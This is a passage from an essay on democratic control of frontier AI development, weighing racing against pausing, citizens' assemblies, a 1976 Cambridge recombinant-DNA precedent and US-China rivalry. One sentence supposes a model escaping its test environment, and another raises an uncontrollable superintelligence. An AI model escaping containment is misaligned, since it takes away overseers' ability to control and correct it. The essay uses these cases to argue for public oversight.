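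This objection is right about legitimacy, but it applies at least as strongly to racing. Executives who continue at full speed haven't asked the public either, and their decision is harder to undo. A legislature can tell five laboratories to speed up if voters dislike the results of a slowdown, but no later vote will help if those laboratories build a superintelligence that nobody can control.

The objection is therefore a reason to have the public confirm or reject an agreement rather than leave it to the executives. The Constitutional Convention, which Winner imagined the founders sleeping through, is a good precedent. Its delegates met in secret, but their draft took effect only after elected state conventions had debated and ratified it. Amodei seems to accept part of this. According to Eunews, he thinks regulating every American frontier company would work best, but wants voluntary coordination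 in the meantime because laws take time. The danger is that the laws never pass. Executives can drop a voluntary limit as easily as they adopt it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

### Too slow, or too national

The opposite objection is that democratic procedure can't keep up with AI. Boiler regulation took 36 years, and even Ireland's assembly and referendum took about eighteen months.

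Public deliberation can be quick if the work stops while it happens. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on the riskier recombinant DNA experiments, which national rules by then allowed. It appointed a board of residents, including a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business, who questioned scientists on both sides. The board recommended letting the research go ahead with extra precautions, and the council made the precautions law in February 1977, seven months after the process began. Biologists had warned that laypeople couldn't judge such work, but the board's report was careful, and the city later became a centre of biotechnology. The process was possible because the universities waited, so pacing AI could give the public time to decide as well as giving researchers time to work on safety.

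Some decisions can't wait seven months. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, then review afterwards whether they acted legitimately. For example, the assembly might decide whether a regulator may shut down a training run after a model escapes its test environment, and for how long. The limits could be badly chosen, because its members would have to imagine emergencies that hadn't happened yet.

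Rivalry between countries is the harder problem. David Sacks, a White House adviser, has told AI labs that they are free to slow down on their own, and Beijing has warned against "vicious competition" while objecting to American chip controls, according to Eunews. Amodei says that companies in democratic countries can't slow down by more than America's lead over China. Nobody knows exactly how large that lead is, and some estimates come from companies that would prefer not to slow down.

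A national law could still achieve something, even if it is "too national." The Korea Times puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. An American law could therefore reach most of the industry, and American and Chinese laws together could reach about nine tenths of it. But those two governments would be deciding for everybody else, and China's doesn't hold free elections.

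Landemore and Tang want a global citizens' assembly, independent of the laboratories and national governments, to make such a decision more credible. They see the race as a stag hunt, which trust could end. That trust would require verification and a witness all sides believe, and they propose the assembly as the witness. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, though its first subject was climate change. The Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to include assemblies in international talks on AI.

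A global assembly could tell governments what a cross-section of humanity would accept, which no laboratory can credibly claim to know. But it couldn't inspect a data centre, and its Chinese members would need to be free to disagree with their government in public. The European panel avoided both problems because its members came from democracies that already share a parliament and a court.
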